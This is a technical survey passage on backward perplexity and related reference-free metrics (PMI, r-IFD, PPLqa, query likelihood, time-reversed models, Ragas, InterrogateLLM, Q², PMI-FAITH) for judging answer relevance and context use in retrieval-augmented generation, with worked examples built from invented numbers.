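Backward perplexity, or reverse-direction perplexity, doesn't seem to have a standard name or a clear originator, and several other measurements have confusingly similar names. No published study seems to report it alongside a noun-overlap score.

Backward perplexity puts the answer before the question, but each text still runs from left to right. Some researchers instead train models on text in reversed token order, so that the model predicts each token from the ones that come after it. Yerram and colleagues tried both a model trained this way and an ordinary model with a prompt.

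In research on text generation, "reverse perplexity" measures how varied the generated text is. *SALSA-TEXT* (2018) trains a new language model on 100,000 generated sentences, then computes that model's perplexity on real text. If the generator produces only a narrow range of sentences, the new model predicts real text badly and the reverse perplexity is high. *ARAML* (2019) uses the same measure and attributes the high values of several older generators to a lack of variety.

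"Generative perplexity" is the perplexity that a fixed scorer assigns to a generator's output. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) shows that a generator can lower this score by producing less varied text, so a low value does not prove that the text is realistic.

### What the score measures

Bayes' rule relates the two directions: P(q | a) = P(a | q) × P(q) / P(a). Taking logarithms and moving ln P(q) to the left gives

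ln P(q | a) − ln P(q) = ln P(a | q) − ln P(a)

Both sides equal the pointwise mutual information of the question and the answer, PMI(q; a). The forward contrast was also a PMI, but it linked the answer to the context. Substituting into the definition gives

backward perplexity = perplexity(q) × exp( −PMI(q; a) / |q| )

For a single question, perplexity(q) and |q| are fixed, so the answer with the lowest backward perplexity has the highest PMI with the question. The second factor, r-IFD, is therefore another form of PMI per question token. Averaging PMI over many prompts and responses gives mutual information. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) uses this average to describe how well a model captures the association between prompts and responses.

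The right-hand side of the equation explains why generic answers score badly. Compare answer A with "It was put up a long time ago by skilled workers", using invented log-probabilities:

| Answer | Log-probability given the question | Log-probability alone | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −30 | −55 | 25 |
| Vague answer | −20 | −25 | 5 |

Ranking the answers by their probability given the question would put the vague one first, because it uses common words in a common order. But those words are almost as probable without the question, since they could describe any old building. Subtracting each answer's log-probability without the question removes this advantage, and A then scores much higher. Backward perplexity makes the same correction without requiring P(a) to be computed.

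### Why the equation holds only roughly

Bayes' rule applies to probabilities from a single joint distribution. In practice, an evaluator estimates P(q | a) with a prompt that asks for a question and P(a | q) with a prompt that asks for an answer. Nothing in the scoring model's training forces the two estimates to be consistent with each other. Its training data also probably contains far more questions followed by answers than the reverse.

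Forward and backward perplexities differ slightly even without prompts. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved that a text has the same perplexity whatever order its tokens come in, provided the probabilities come from one true distribution. They trained 27 GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers, some with the tokens in normal order, some in reverse and some shuffled in a fixed way. The forward and backward models' perplexities correlated above 0.99 across 9,413 texts, but the forward models' were consistently a little lower, and the gap widened with model size. Models trained on shuffled text had much higher perplexities.

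This experiment is only indirect evidence about backward perplexity, because it reversed tokens within a text and used a separate model for each order. Luo and colleagues criticise earlier studies for confusing reversed tokens with a reversed logical order, such as putting an answer before its question. A model that switches between two prompts could well be less consistent than their forward and backward models.

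The prompt can also distort r-IFD. Li and colleagues compute the numerator with a prompt to guess the instruction, and the denominator without a prompt. The prompt alone should make almost any instruction more predictable, so even an irrelevant answer might score below 1. The comparison would be fairer if both used the same prompt, with the answer left out of the denominator.

None of this changes the ranking of answers to the same question, because they share the same prompt and the same P(q). But the ranking reflects how strongly the scorer associates question and answer in the backward direction, and a forward calculation may give a different order.

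### A worked example

Suppose "When was the Halden bridge built, and by whom?" is ten tokens long. The log-probabilities below are invented.

| Text before the question | Log-probability of the question | Backward perplexity | PMI | r-IFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −40 | 54.6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Answer A | −15 | 4.5 | 25 | 0.08 |
| Answer B | −15 | 4.5 | 25 | 0.08 |
| "It was put up a long time ago by skilled workers." | −35 | 33.1 | 5 | 0.61 |
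| "When was the Halden bridge built, and by whom?" | −5 | 1.6 | 35 | 0.03 |

For answer A, the average log-probability is −1.5, so the perplexity is exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5. The vague answer scores much worse, as it should on a test of relevance and specificity.

Answers A and B get the same score, although only A follows the context. Both name the Halden bridge, give a date and mention who built it, which is enough to make the question predictable. Whether the date is 1911 or the 1920s hardly affects the score, because the question contains neither. Real answers would seldom tie exactly, but the formula does not include the context, so the score cannot distinguish an answer that agrees with the source from one that does not.

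The score can still contribute to a test of context use if the context is what made the answer specific. Suppose a generator writes the vague answer when it has only the question, and answer A when it also has the sentence about the bridge. Backward perplexity falls from 33.1 to 4.5, and the added context is a plausible cause. The evidence of context use comes from rerunning the generator with different context, and backward perplexity only describes how the answer changed. The test would fail for a generator that invents details. If it wrote B without the context and A with it, the score would stay at 4.5 even though the context had supplied every fact in A.

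The last row gets the best score even though it only copies the question and contains no answer. Copying the question also scored fairly well on ROUGE-L in the ELI5 experiment, but a better system could still beat that score. Almost nothing can beat it on backward perplexity, because few texts make a question easier to predict than the question itself does.

Repetition also affects the scores of ordinary answers. In an example from Li and colleagues, the instruction is to identify the type of the sentence "I drove to the store yesterday", and the response is "Declarative sentence." The response is correct, but it doesn't help predict the quoted sentence. Its r-IFD is 0.921, meaning that it lowers the perplexity of the instruction by only about 8%. The response "'I drove to the store yesterday' is a declarative sentence" would give the user no more information, but would almost certainly have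 a much lower r-IFD. For comparison, a short program that reverses a linked list had an r-IFD of 0.148 with the instruction "Reverse a linked list."

Li and colleagues regard the terse response as vague and in need of improvement. That may be reasonable for training data, but it would be the wrong way to judge an answer. Any short factual answer has the same problem, because "Berlin" or "1911" answers thousands of different questions.

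Even for choosing training data, the evidence for r-IFD is thin. Li and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite training examples, then used r-IFD and a forward counterpart, IFD, to decide which rewrites to keep. GPT-4 compared the resulting model's answers to 218 instructions with those of models trained on other selections:

| Other model's selection method | Wins for the model using both scores | Ties | Losses |
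|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81 | 94 | 43 |
| r-IFD only | 74 | 96 | 48 |
| IFD only | 58 | 107 | 53 |

Selecting examples by r-IFD alone was apparently only slightly better than selecting them at random. Adding r-IFD to IFD gave 58 wins to 53, a difference that could easily be chance. These comparisons test how useful the examples are for training, so they provide little evidence about whether r-IFD can judge a finished answer.

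### Possible repairs

An evaluator could mask shared words so that an answer doesn't score well just by repeating the question. Vankov and colleagues do this in the forward direction with ConSens, which leaves out the answer's words that also occur in the question. Masking doesn't transfer easily to backward perplexity, and nobody seems to have tested it there. If the score skips every question word that the answer contains, an answer that copies the question verbatim leaves nothing to score. For answer A, only "when", "and", "whom" and the punctuation remain. The score might then show whether the answer supplies a time and a person, but it would rest on very few tokens.

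Deleting the shared words from the answer instead would remove "Halden bridge" from A. The answer would then no longer name its subject, so a relevant answer would score like an irrelevant one.

Another possible repair is to subtract the score of a₀, an answer the same generator wrote without the context:

difference = ln P(q | a) − ln P(q | a₀)

If a₀ is the vague answer, the difference for A is −15 − (−35), or 20. Taking the difference also cancels any advantage the generator gets from habitually restating the question, as long as it does so in both runs. But if a₀ is answer B, the difference is zero, for the reason given above. This fix also appears to be untested.

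It may seem natural to add the context to the scorer's prompt as well. The gain in the question's log-probability is then

ln P(q | a, c) − ln P(q | c) = ln P(a | q, c) − ln P(a | c)

Both terms on the right-hand side include the context, but only one includes the question, so the score measures how much the answer depends on the question. It is another measure of relevance, and there is no reason to expect it to separate A from B.

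A backward score that depends on context use has to predict the context instead of the question:

ln P(c | q, a) − ln P(c | q) = ln P(a | q, c) − ln P(a | q)

Answer A makes "1911", "Ruth Okoro" and "granite" in the context much easier to predict, while answer B helps very little. But the right-hand side is the forward contrast, which the evaluator can compute by scoring a short answer. For the backward version, the evaluator might have to score thousands of tokens of context, most of them unrelated to the answer, and would at best get the same number.

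Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a score that does include the context, the PMI between a document and the question. The score correlated with answer accuracy, and they used it to select and construct better prompts. It may indicate whether a document suits a question before the generator writes anything, but because it leaves out the answer, it cannot show whether the generator used the document.

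### PPLqa

Friedland, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *PPLqa*, also combine the question and the answer in a perplexity score, with the aim of ranking language models without reference answers. Like backward perplexity, PPLqa leaves out the context. It is the difference between the perplexity of the question and answer joined together and that of the answer alone:

PPLqa = | PPL(qa) − PPL(a) |

Lower values are supposed to mean better answers. Friedland and colleagues reason that an unrelated answer will raise PPL(qa), and that subtracting PPL(a) makes answers of different lengths comparable.

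The link with backward perplexity follows from P(q, a) = P(a) × P(q | a), with the same caveat about Bayes' rule as before. With |a| for the number of tokens in the answer,

ln PPL(qa) = [ |a| × ln PPL(a) + |q| × ln PPL(q | a) ] / ( |a| + |q| )

PPL(qa) therefore lies between the answer's own perplexity and the backward perplexity. PPLqa is zero when these two are equal and grows with the difference between them, whichever is larger. A very relevant answer can score badly because its backward perplexity is far below its own perplexity.

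The next table continues the bridge example with invented lengths and log-probabilities. The last row contains a sentence that is unrelated to the question and doesn't change the question's probability.

| Answer | Tokens | PPL(a) | Backward perplexity | PPL(qa) | PPLqa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15.6 | 4.5 | 10.3 | 5.3 |
| B | 20 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| Vague | 10 | 12.2 | 33.1 | 20.1 | 7.9 |
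| Question repeated | 10 | 54.6 | 1.6 | 9.5 | 45.1 |
| Unrelated sentence | 10 | 54.6 | 54.6 | 54.6 | 0.0 |

PPLqa heavily penalises repetition, which is an advantage over backward perplexity. But it gives the unrelated sentence a perfect score, and it ranks B above A because B has no rare names.

Long, fluent answers are less likely to cause this problem. Their perplexity is often lower than the question's, in which case a more relevant answer does lower PPLqa. Length seems to matter a lot, judging by figures from Li and colleagues. In the original version of one training set, responses averaged 66 tokens and a perplexity of 82.6, compared with 34.3 for the instructions. After a stronger model rewrote the set, responses averaged 377 tokens and a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 13.6 for the instructions. PPLqa is more likely to behave as intended on the rewritten set, which fits Friedland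 and colleagues' advice to use it for long answers.

But PPLqa also favours longer answers, regardless of quality. As an answer grows, the question becomes a smaller part of the joined text, and PPL(qa) approaches PPL(a). If A were 200 tokens long with the same two perplexities, its PPLqa would fall from 5.3 to 0.9. Friedland and colleagues report negative correlations between length and perplexity in 15 of 16 cases, but these are for PPL(qa), so they don't show whether the subtraction removes the effect of length.

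In their largest test, Friedland and colleagues used 3,360 human comparisons of two responses from MT-Bench, a collection of open-ended tasks. When people preferred one response, PPLqa ranked the same one higher about two thirds of the time. Its overall accuracy was only 51.1%, apparently because nearly a quarter of the comparisons were ties, which PPLqa can't predict. It did slightly better than GPTScore (49.1%), which also uses token probabilities, and clearly better than G-EVAL (43.3%), in which a model grades each response from 1 to 5. All three used Mistral 7B as the scorer. Friedland and colleagues don't report how often people preferred the longer response, so PPLqa's lead might partly come from favoring longer responses.

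People compared answers from two similar Amazon models on 200 questions about AI, macroeconomics, astronomy and electronics. PPLqa agreed with them 59% of the time. G-EVAL chose the same model almost every time and still agreed with them 57% of the time, so PPLqa was hardly better than a fixed choice. When Friedland and colleagues added prompts written for GPTScore, such as a question about whether the AI is coherent, agreement fell to 41%.

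## Experiments with reverse-direction scoring

Researchers have mostly used reverse-direction scores to choose among candidates for the same question, such as documents to retrieve, replies to send or answers to keep.

### Query likelihood and dialogue

The idea began in document search. In 1998, Ponte and Croft proposed ranking documents by P(q | d), the probability of the user's query q given the document d. This method is called query likelihood, and *A Polya Urn Document Language Model for Improved Information Retrieval* (2015) still described it as the predominant way to rank documents with language models. It assumes, as *PROP* (2020) explains, that users have a reasonable idea of which words the ideal document would contain. The simplest version multiplies the frequencies of the query's words t₁ to tₘ in the document:

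P(q | d) = P(t₁ | d) × P(t₂ | d) × … × P(tₘ | d)

The sentence about the Halden bridge has 15 words, so the query "Halden bridge" gets a probability of 1/15 × 1/15, or 1/225. "Halden bridge height" gets zero because "height" isn't in the sentence. To avoid this, search systems use smoothing, which mixes in each word's frequency across the whole collection. Newer systems replace the word counts with a neural network trained to produce queries from documents, as *A Modern Perspective on Query Likelihood with Deep Generative Retrieval Models* (2021) describes.

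Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, used the reverse direction to fix a fault in chatbots. Asked someone's age, their baseline model gave "I don't know" an average log-probability of −0.79 and "Twenty-five" only −1.64. To penalise replies that are probable whatever the user says, they subtracted a share λ of the reply's log-probability without the message. With q for the message and a for the reply, Bayes' rule turns this into a mixture of the two directions:

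ln P(a | q) − λ ln P(a) = (1 − λ) ln P(a | q) + λ ln P(q | a) − λ ln P(q)

The last term is the same for every reply to a given message, so it doesn't affect the ranking. But P(q | a) can only be computed once the reply is complete. The system therefore used an ordinary model to produce a long list of candidate replies, then reranked them with the help of a second model trained with messages and replies swapped.

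On Twitter conversations, reranking raised BLEU, which here measures overlap with human replies, from 4.31 to 5.22. The number of distinct two-word sequences per generated word rose from 0.107 to 0.270. Human judges also preferred the reranked replies, but their instructions were to favour specific replies over generic ones, so their preference is only weak evidence of other qualities.

Reranking can't make up for a poor list of candidates. On film dialogue, reranking raised BLEU only from 1.28 to 1.44, while a method that applied the penalty during generation reached 1.74. Li, Galley and colleagues attribute the small gain to the candidates, which remained conservative. Four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the baseline's replies to the film dialogue messages.

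In *Improving Response Quality with Backward Reasoning in Open-domain Dialogue Systems*, Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2021) used the reverse direction in training, teaching one model both to reply and to infer the preceding turn from the reply. The model inferred only that turn because a short reply contains too little information to predict a long conversation. Annotators preferred its replies to those of a reranking system by 48% to 42% on one dataset and 40% to 34% on another. These leads are small for 200 dialogues per dataset. On one dataset, the new model barely beat an older one without the reverse step. In many of its losses, the older model had given a generic but acceptable reply. Li and colleagues warn that the reverse step can encourage replies that are relevant but inappropriate.

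### Time-reversed language models

Yerram and colleagues ran the most extensive tests of reverse scoring on modern language models. They call any model that scores or generates a question from an answer a time-reversed language model, and compared three versions:

- An ordinary model, trained to predict the next token and prompted to produce a question from an answer.
- A reverse-trained model, which learned from scratch to predict the previous token. It reads "built in 1911" as "1911 in built", and scores the question in reversed order too.
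- A model trained on text in both orders, which they tested in each.

All three models belonged to the PaLM2-Otter family and had further training on instructions. A fourth model from the family, the forward scorer, was trained in the normal order and scored the answer given the question.

#### Choosing among 16 answers

Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote 16 answers to each of the 805 questions in AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following. Each scorer then selected one answer per question, and GPT-4 compared it with its own answer. GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers, so AlpacaEval also reports a length-corrected win rate.

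| Scorer | What it predicts | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Uncorrected win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-trained model | Question from answer | 32.4 | 24.4 |
| Model trained in both orders, used in reverse | Question from answer | 31.2 | 22.7 |
| Model trained in both orders, used normally | Question from answer | 30.6 | 22.9 |
| Ordinary model with a reverse prompt | Question from answer | 29.2 | 22.7 |
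| Gemini's own probabilities | Answer from question | 27.1 | 17.7 |
| None (a single answer) | – | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Forward scorer | Answer from question | 24.3 | 17.1 |

The cleanest comparison is between the forward scorer and the ordinary model with a reverse prompt, because both read text in the normal order and had similar training. The reverse-prompted model, which predicts the question from the answer, had a win rate about five points higher than the forward scorer. The forward scorer did no better than taking a single answer, even though it chose from 16 candidates.

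The advantage of reverse training over a reverse prompt is less certain. It is 3.2 points with the length correction but 1.7 without it, and each uncorrected win rate has a standard error of about 1.2 points. An evaluator who wants to compute backward perplexity with an existing model would probably do nearly as well with a reverse prompt.

Yerram and colleagues also explain mathematically why the two directions select different answers. Their analysis concerns a generator that learns to maximise a score while staying close to its original behaviour, which picking the best of several samples approximates. If the score is the generator's own log-probability, the new probability of an answer is proportional to P(a | q)^(1+α), where α is larger the further the generator may move. This only makes already probable answers more probable. With the reverse score, it is proportional to

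P(a | q) × P(q | a)^α

If Bayes' rule held exactly between the two models, this would be proportional to P(a | q)^(1+α) / P(a)^α. The denominator penalises answers that are likely regardless of the question, much like the penalty in the chatbot study.

The result supports using backward scores to measure answer quality, as judged by GPT-4. It provides no evidence about context use, because the test doesn't supply source documents. It also doesn't show whether the scorers gave better scores to answers that restated the question, which is the main weakness of backward perplexity.

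#### Finding the source of a summary

The second task does involve sources. Yerram and colleagues took news articles with short human-written highlights and searched for the article sentence that best supports each highlight. The simplest search scores every sentence in the article, either by predicting the highlight from the sentence or the sentence from the highlight.

The choices were graded by the similarity between the embeddings of the selected sentence and the highlight. The reverse-trained model scored 53.2 when it predicted the highlight, and the ordinary model scored 45.0. The forward scorer, which predicted the article sentence, scored only 9.3, and a reverse-trained model that also predicted the article sentence scored 7.6. The large gap between predicting the highlight and predicting the article sentence therefore comes from the choice of text to predict, not the order of the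 tokens.

The gap persisted with a faster method that repeatedly halves the article and keeps the more promising half (45.1 against 5.9). It also persisted when the scorer removed one sentence at a time and measured the effect (36.3 against 4.7).

This is closer to attribution than choosing answers is, but it tests support rather than attribution, because a sentence whose meaning resembles the highlight gets a good grade whether or not the journalist used that sentence. The grades also come from automatic similarity scores, so a scorer that preferred near-copies of the highlight would do well.

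#### Finding documents

The third task was query likelihood with modern models. The measure was NDCG@10, which has a maximum of 100 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Scorer | What it predicts | MS MARCO | NF-Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-trained model | Query from document | 61.5 | 43.2 |
| Ordinary model with a reverse prompt | Query from document | 54.5 | 48.1 |
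| Forward scorer | Document from query | 53.0 | 3.9 |
| Reverse-trained model | Document from query | 52.1 | 4.0 |

MS MARCO pairs simple questions with ten passages each. NF-Corpus has 323 plain-English queries and about 3,600 medical documents full of technical terms. For an ordinary model, the scoring direction made little difference on MS MARCO but a large one on NF-Corpus. The reverse-trained model did worse than the ordinary one on NF-Corpus, which is another reason to doubt that reverse training is generally better.

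#### Why predicting the shorter text works better

Yerram and colleagues conclude that models can predict a text with little information from one with much more easily than the reverse. A medical abstract contains most of what a reader needs to guess a short query about it, but the query gives almost no help in guessing the abstract's details. The researchers expect reverse scoring to help most when documents and queries differ greatly in complexity, which fits the contrast between the two collections.

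Another explanation is the one that applied to vague answers about the bridge. P(d | q) depends heavily on how predictable the document is by itself, while P(q | d) always concerns the same query. With invented log-probabilities, suppose the query alone has a log-probability of −30:

| Document | Alone | Given the query | PMI | Query given the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical abstract that answers the query | −400 | −380 | 20 | −10 |
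| Short, simple text on another subject | −150 | −149 | 1 | −29 |

The irrelevant text has the higher forward score (−149, against −380 for the abstract), but the abstract has the higher reverse score. Subtracting each document's unconditional log-probability from its forward score would also rank the abstract first. Averaging the forward score over tokens would correct for the documents' lengths, but not for their technical vocabulary.

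The reported forward baselines don't include this subtraction, so the experiments can't separate the two explanations. They show that raw forward probabilities rank documents very poorly, but they don't show the same for the forward contrasts used to measure context use, which do include such a subtraction.

Yerram and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only tasks that pair a short query with a long answer. Their results may not carry over to short factual answers such as "1911".

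### Predicting the question from the context

Liu and colleagues used the PMI between a question and its context to find a good order for retrieved documents:

PMI(q; c) = ln P(q | c) − ln P(q)

For a fixed question, PMI ranks contexts in the same way as query likelihood. Earlier work had found that models answer best when the document containing the answer is at the beginning or end of the context. Liu and colleagues changed only the order of the documents and found that PMI follows a similar U-shaped curve as the document with the answer moves.

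The experiments covered six models on Natural Questions with 10, 20 and 30 documents. In 17 of the 18 combinations, accuracy was higher with the document order that had the highest PMI than with the one that had the lowest. With 20 documents, the differences ranged from 0.2 points for MPT 7B to 5.1 for Llama 3 8B.

The results on ELI5 were weaker. Each reference answer consists of three claims, and the score is the share of them that the model's answer contains. The high-PMI order did better in 24 of 30 comparisons, mostly by less than a point. One of the 24 is doubtful because the results table gives identical figures for two different models.

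The PMI can be computed without knowing the answer, so Liu and colleagues also used it to select an order. The next table shows accuracy with 20 documents per question for Natural Questions and 10 for ELI5:

| Model | Natural Questions, average order | Natural Questions, highest PMI | Natural Questions, answer document first | ELI5, average order | ELI5, highest PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 62.9 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
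| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.7 | 51.3 | 66.9 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 61.5 | 63.3 | 66.4 | 16.1 | 16.9 |

The gains are modest, and for Llama 3.1 8B the method achieves less than a fifth of the gain from placing the answer document first. But it adds only about 0.8 seconds to a response that takes 10 seconds to generate.

P(q | c) doesn't depend on the answer, unlike backward perplexity, which uses P(q | a). With the sentence about the Halden bridge as context, P(q | c) is the same whether the generator writes answer A, B or C. A generator that answers from memory can score well on both measures.

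The accuracy results from the reordering experiment provide some evidence of context use. Reordering the documents leaves the model's parametric knowledge unchanged, so a consistent change in accuracy means that the context influenced some answers. PMI helps predict which order will work well, but it can't identify the answers that changed.

### Generating questions instead of scoring one

When token probabilities aren't available, an evaluator can instead have a model write questions from the answer and compare them with the original.

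#### Answer relevance in Ragas

The relevance score in the Ragas toolkit works this way:

1. Give a language model the answer and ask it to generate n questions.
2. Convert the original question q and each generated question qᵢ into embeddings.
3. Average the cosine similarities, which are higher the more closely two embeddings point in the same direction.

answer relevance = (1/n) × Σ sim(q, qᵢ)

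To test the score, Es and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 50 questions about recent events twice, once normally and once with instructions to answer incompletely. Human annotators chose the more relevant answer in each pair, and the score agreed with them 78% of the time. Asking ChatGPT to grade each answer from 0 to 10 gave 52% agreement, and asking it to pick the better answer gave 40%, worse than guessing. The sample is small and covers only one kind of irrelevance, deliberately incomplete answers.

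*ARES* (2023), which prepares a separate language-model judge for each part of a retrieval system, reports answer-relevance accuracy averaging 14.4 percentage points higher than that of Ragas. *ragR* (2026), a package for the programming language R, uses a language-model judge to produce its own Ragas-style scores. These generally agreed with two human annotators, but less so on which statements were unsupported.

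Generating questions works with any model that can write text, and a person can read the questions to see why an answer scored badly. But the score depends on which questions the model writes. For answer A, it might write "What is the Halden bridge made of?", which differs from the user's question although A answers both. Backward perplexity avoids this because it scores the user's own question.

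The similarity measure is another source of error. "When was the Halden bridge built?" and "When was the Halden bridge demolished?" would probably have similar embeddings, although they have different answers. Generating more questions reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct this error. Like backward perplexity, the method doesn't use the context, so answers A and B should score about equally.

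#### InterrogateLLM

Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024), in *InterrogateLLM*, used a similar procedure to detect factual errors in answers written without any source:

1. Show the generator several example questions with answers, then the real question, and record its answer.
2. Reverse the examples so that each answer comes before its question, and add the new answer at the end.
3. Have one or more models reconstruct the question five times each, with increasing randomness.
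4. Average the embedding similarity between the reconstructions and the original question, and flag the answer as a hallucination if the average is below a threshold.

One test asked for the cast of a film, given its title and year. An answer counted as a hallucination if its overlap with the true cast was below 80%. Overlap was the number of names in both lists divided by the number in either. By this strict rule, 87% of Llama 2 7B's answers were hallucinations. InterrogateLLM, using three models to reconstruct the questions, detected hallucinations with a balanced accuracy of 81% (the average of its accuracy on hallucinated and on correct answers).

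Its AUC on these answers was 0.874, compared with 0.820 for SelfCheckGPT, which has a model answer the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree. Most of this advantage came from using other models to reconstruct the questions. When Llama 2 7B alone reconstructed them, the AUC was 0.823 for films, almost the same as SelfCheckGPT's, and 0.761 for books, below SelfCheckGPT's 0.784.

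The method is still competitive with other simple detectors. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on seven benchmarks, including factual questions, mathematics and programming. Its average AUC was about 0.71 for both Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, slightly above the best of five other methods that need no training.

InterrogateLLM can detect false answers where backward perplexity can't distinguish A from B, because a list of actors doesn't contain the film's title. To reconstruct the question, the model has to recover the title from its knowledge of who appeared in the film, and a wrong cast is likely to suggest another title. If the answer included the title, the model could copy it into the question even if every actor was wrong.

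This makes the method a poor choice for measuring context use, because the score is likely to be lowest when the context supplies facts that the model hasn't learned. Suppose a generator reads the context and correctly answers a question about a bridge with "1911, by Ruth Okoro". A model that has learned nothing about Okoro can't recover the bridge's name, so the method would probably flag the answer as a hallucination.

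#### Q²

Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, brought the source into the procedure. They never compare the generated questions with the user's question, and instead check whether the source and the response answer them in the same way:

1. Mark the names and noun phrases in the response.
2. For each one, generate a question that it answers.
3. Answer the question from the response, and discard it if the result differs from the marked phrase. Also discard questions about personal opinions, which they detect by words such as "I" and "my".
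4. Answer the remaining questions from the source, allowing "no answer".
5. Compare each pair of answers. Identical answers score 1. Otherwise, a classifier judges whether the source's answer implies the response's answer (score 1), contradicts it (0) or does neither, in which case the score is their word overlap. A question with no answer in the source scores 0.
6. Average the scores.

For answer B, step 2 might produce "When was the Halden bridge built?" The response gives "the 1920s" and the source gives "1911", so this question should score 0. A question about the steel should have no answer in the source. Answer C is harder to score. For the question "What did Ruth Okoro refuse to use?", a good question-answering model should find no answer, but a weaker one might return "granite", which would give the false statement a full score.

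Honovich and colleagues tested Q² on replies from two chatbots that discuss Wikipedia topics, choosing inconsistent replies that still sounded clear and coherent. Q² scores averaged 0.70 for the first chatbot's consistent replies and 0.24 for its inconsistent ones, compared with 0.76 and 0.14 for the second. Plain word overlap with the source separated the groups much less clearly, averaging 0.43 against 0.30 for the first chatbot and 0.53 against 0.27 for the second.

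With a threshold of 0.5, Q² classified 77.3% of individual replies correctly. The same kind of classifier applied directly to the whole reply and source was right for 65.3%, so breaking the reply into questions helped considerably. Replacing the classifier in step 5 with word overlap lowered accuracy to 73.1%, partly because word overlap can't match "LA" with "Los Angeles". Honovich and colleagues chose the threshold arbitrarily, and tuning it might improve accuracy.

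Unlike the other question-generating methods, Q² measures support. It still can't measure context use, because it compares only finished texts.

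## Testing the metrics against labelled answers and human judgement

To find out whether a score measures context use, an evaluator has to try it on answers whose origin is already known. Four checks matter most:

1. The score separates answers known to use the context from answers known not to.
2. It falls when the evaluator deletes the passage that the answer depends on.
3. It agrees with the labels that people give the answers.
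4. It does not merely track something else, such as length, topic or format.

Studies often report results for the first two checks as an AUC, the probability that a case that should score higher than another does (0.5 is guessing). For the third, many report a rank correlation, which measures how similarly the scores and the labels rank the answers.

Even a commonly used metric can fail the second check. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a faithfulness metric from the DeepEval toolkit. Answers written with retrieved passages averaged between 0.893 and 0.902, depending on the retrieval method, while answers written with no context averaged 0.978. The metric is based on whether claims contradict the context, and no claim can contradict an empty context.

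Human labels are useful for testing a metric only if they vary. For *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three annotators rated the faithfulness of 100 answers from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.78, and a standard measure of agreement between the annotators was 0.01, about what chance would produce. The annotators had hardly disagreed, but the measure was low because almost every rating was near the top of the scale. *Beyond correlation* (2024) points out that when people disagree a lot, a metric can seem to match them better than they match each other. A metric that agrees well with people on one task also may not do so on another. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reviews many later studies that found no correlation, or inconsistent correlations, between established metrics and human judgement.

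A metric can also correlate strongly with human ratings for reasons other than the quality it is meant to measure. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) reports a correlation of nearly 0.7 between human ratings and a score for the retrieved documents, but expresses doubt that the score's ability to measure the documents' relevance fully explains it. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) presents evidence that several metrics for summaries and dialogue may depend on word overlap, perplexity and length.

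### PMI-FAITH on the BEGIN benchmark

Nandwani and colleagues tested PMI-FAITH, their forward contrast for chatbot replies, on a benchmark called BEGIN. It comes from *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) and contains 12,288 replies from four dialogue models, each trained on three collections of conversations about documents. Annotators saw the document, the previous turn and the reply, and chose one of three labels:

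- Fully attributable: the document supports all the information in the reply.
- Not attributable: the document does not support some of the information, whether or not it is true.
- Generic: the reply is too vague to convey anything new, such as "I don't know about that".

Dziri and colleagues trained annotators in two pilot rounds of about 100 examples each. They then had three people label each reply, used the majority label, and dropped any reply that got three different labels. Agreement was fairly good, at 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. About 70% of the replies were not attributable.

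Nandwani and colleagues treated "fully attributable" as the positive class and the other two labels as negative. The F1 in the table measures how well each metric's yes-or-no verdicts match these classes, not how many words two texts share.

| Metric | AUC | Rank correlation | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI-FAITH | 0.907 | 0.597 | 0.697 | 0.834 |
| PMI-FAITH without the conversation | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.643 | 0.818 |
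| Word overlap with the document | 0.804 | 0.449 | 0.531 | 0.677 |
| BERTScore (embedding similarity) | 0.796 | 0.433 | 0.546 | 0.739 |
| Q² | 0.795 | 0.447 | 0.610 | 0.779 |

PMI-FAITH is clearly ahead on every measure. Its rank correlation is 0.597, and even a perfect metric could reach only about 0.73 here, because the labels are yes-or-no and only 23.3% of the replies were positive. Accuracy is less informative, because always answering "no" would have been right 76.7% of the time, more often than word overlap was.

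PMI-FAITH had an F1 of 0.771 on Wizard of Wikipedia, 0.663 on CMU-DoG (conversations about films) and 0.584 on TopicalChat (conversations on many subjects). Q² scored 0.705, 0.543 and 0.487 in the same order. Part of this drop is expected, because F1 tends to fall when positives are rarer, and TopicalChat had the fewest. But the documents also differ in length, averaging 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 in CMU-DoG and 271 in TopicalChat.

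These differences make the overall AUCs harder to interpret. Dziri and colleagues found that the metrics they tested gave higher scores to Wizard of Wikipedia replies whatever their label. Since that collection also had the largest share of supported replies, some of a metric's AUC could come from differences between the collections rather than from detecting support. PMI-FAITH's lead over Q² within each collection suggests its advantage is real, but an AUC for each collection would be better evidence.

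Dziri and colleagues also grouped the replies by how much text they copied from the document. On word overlap, embedding similarity and Q², unsupported replies that copied a lot scored higher on average than supported replies that paraphrased. The analysis did not include PMI-FAITH, so it is uncertain how much the forward contrast favours copying.

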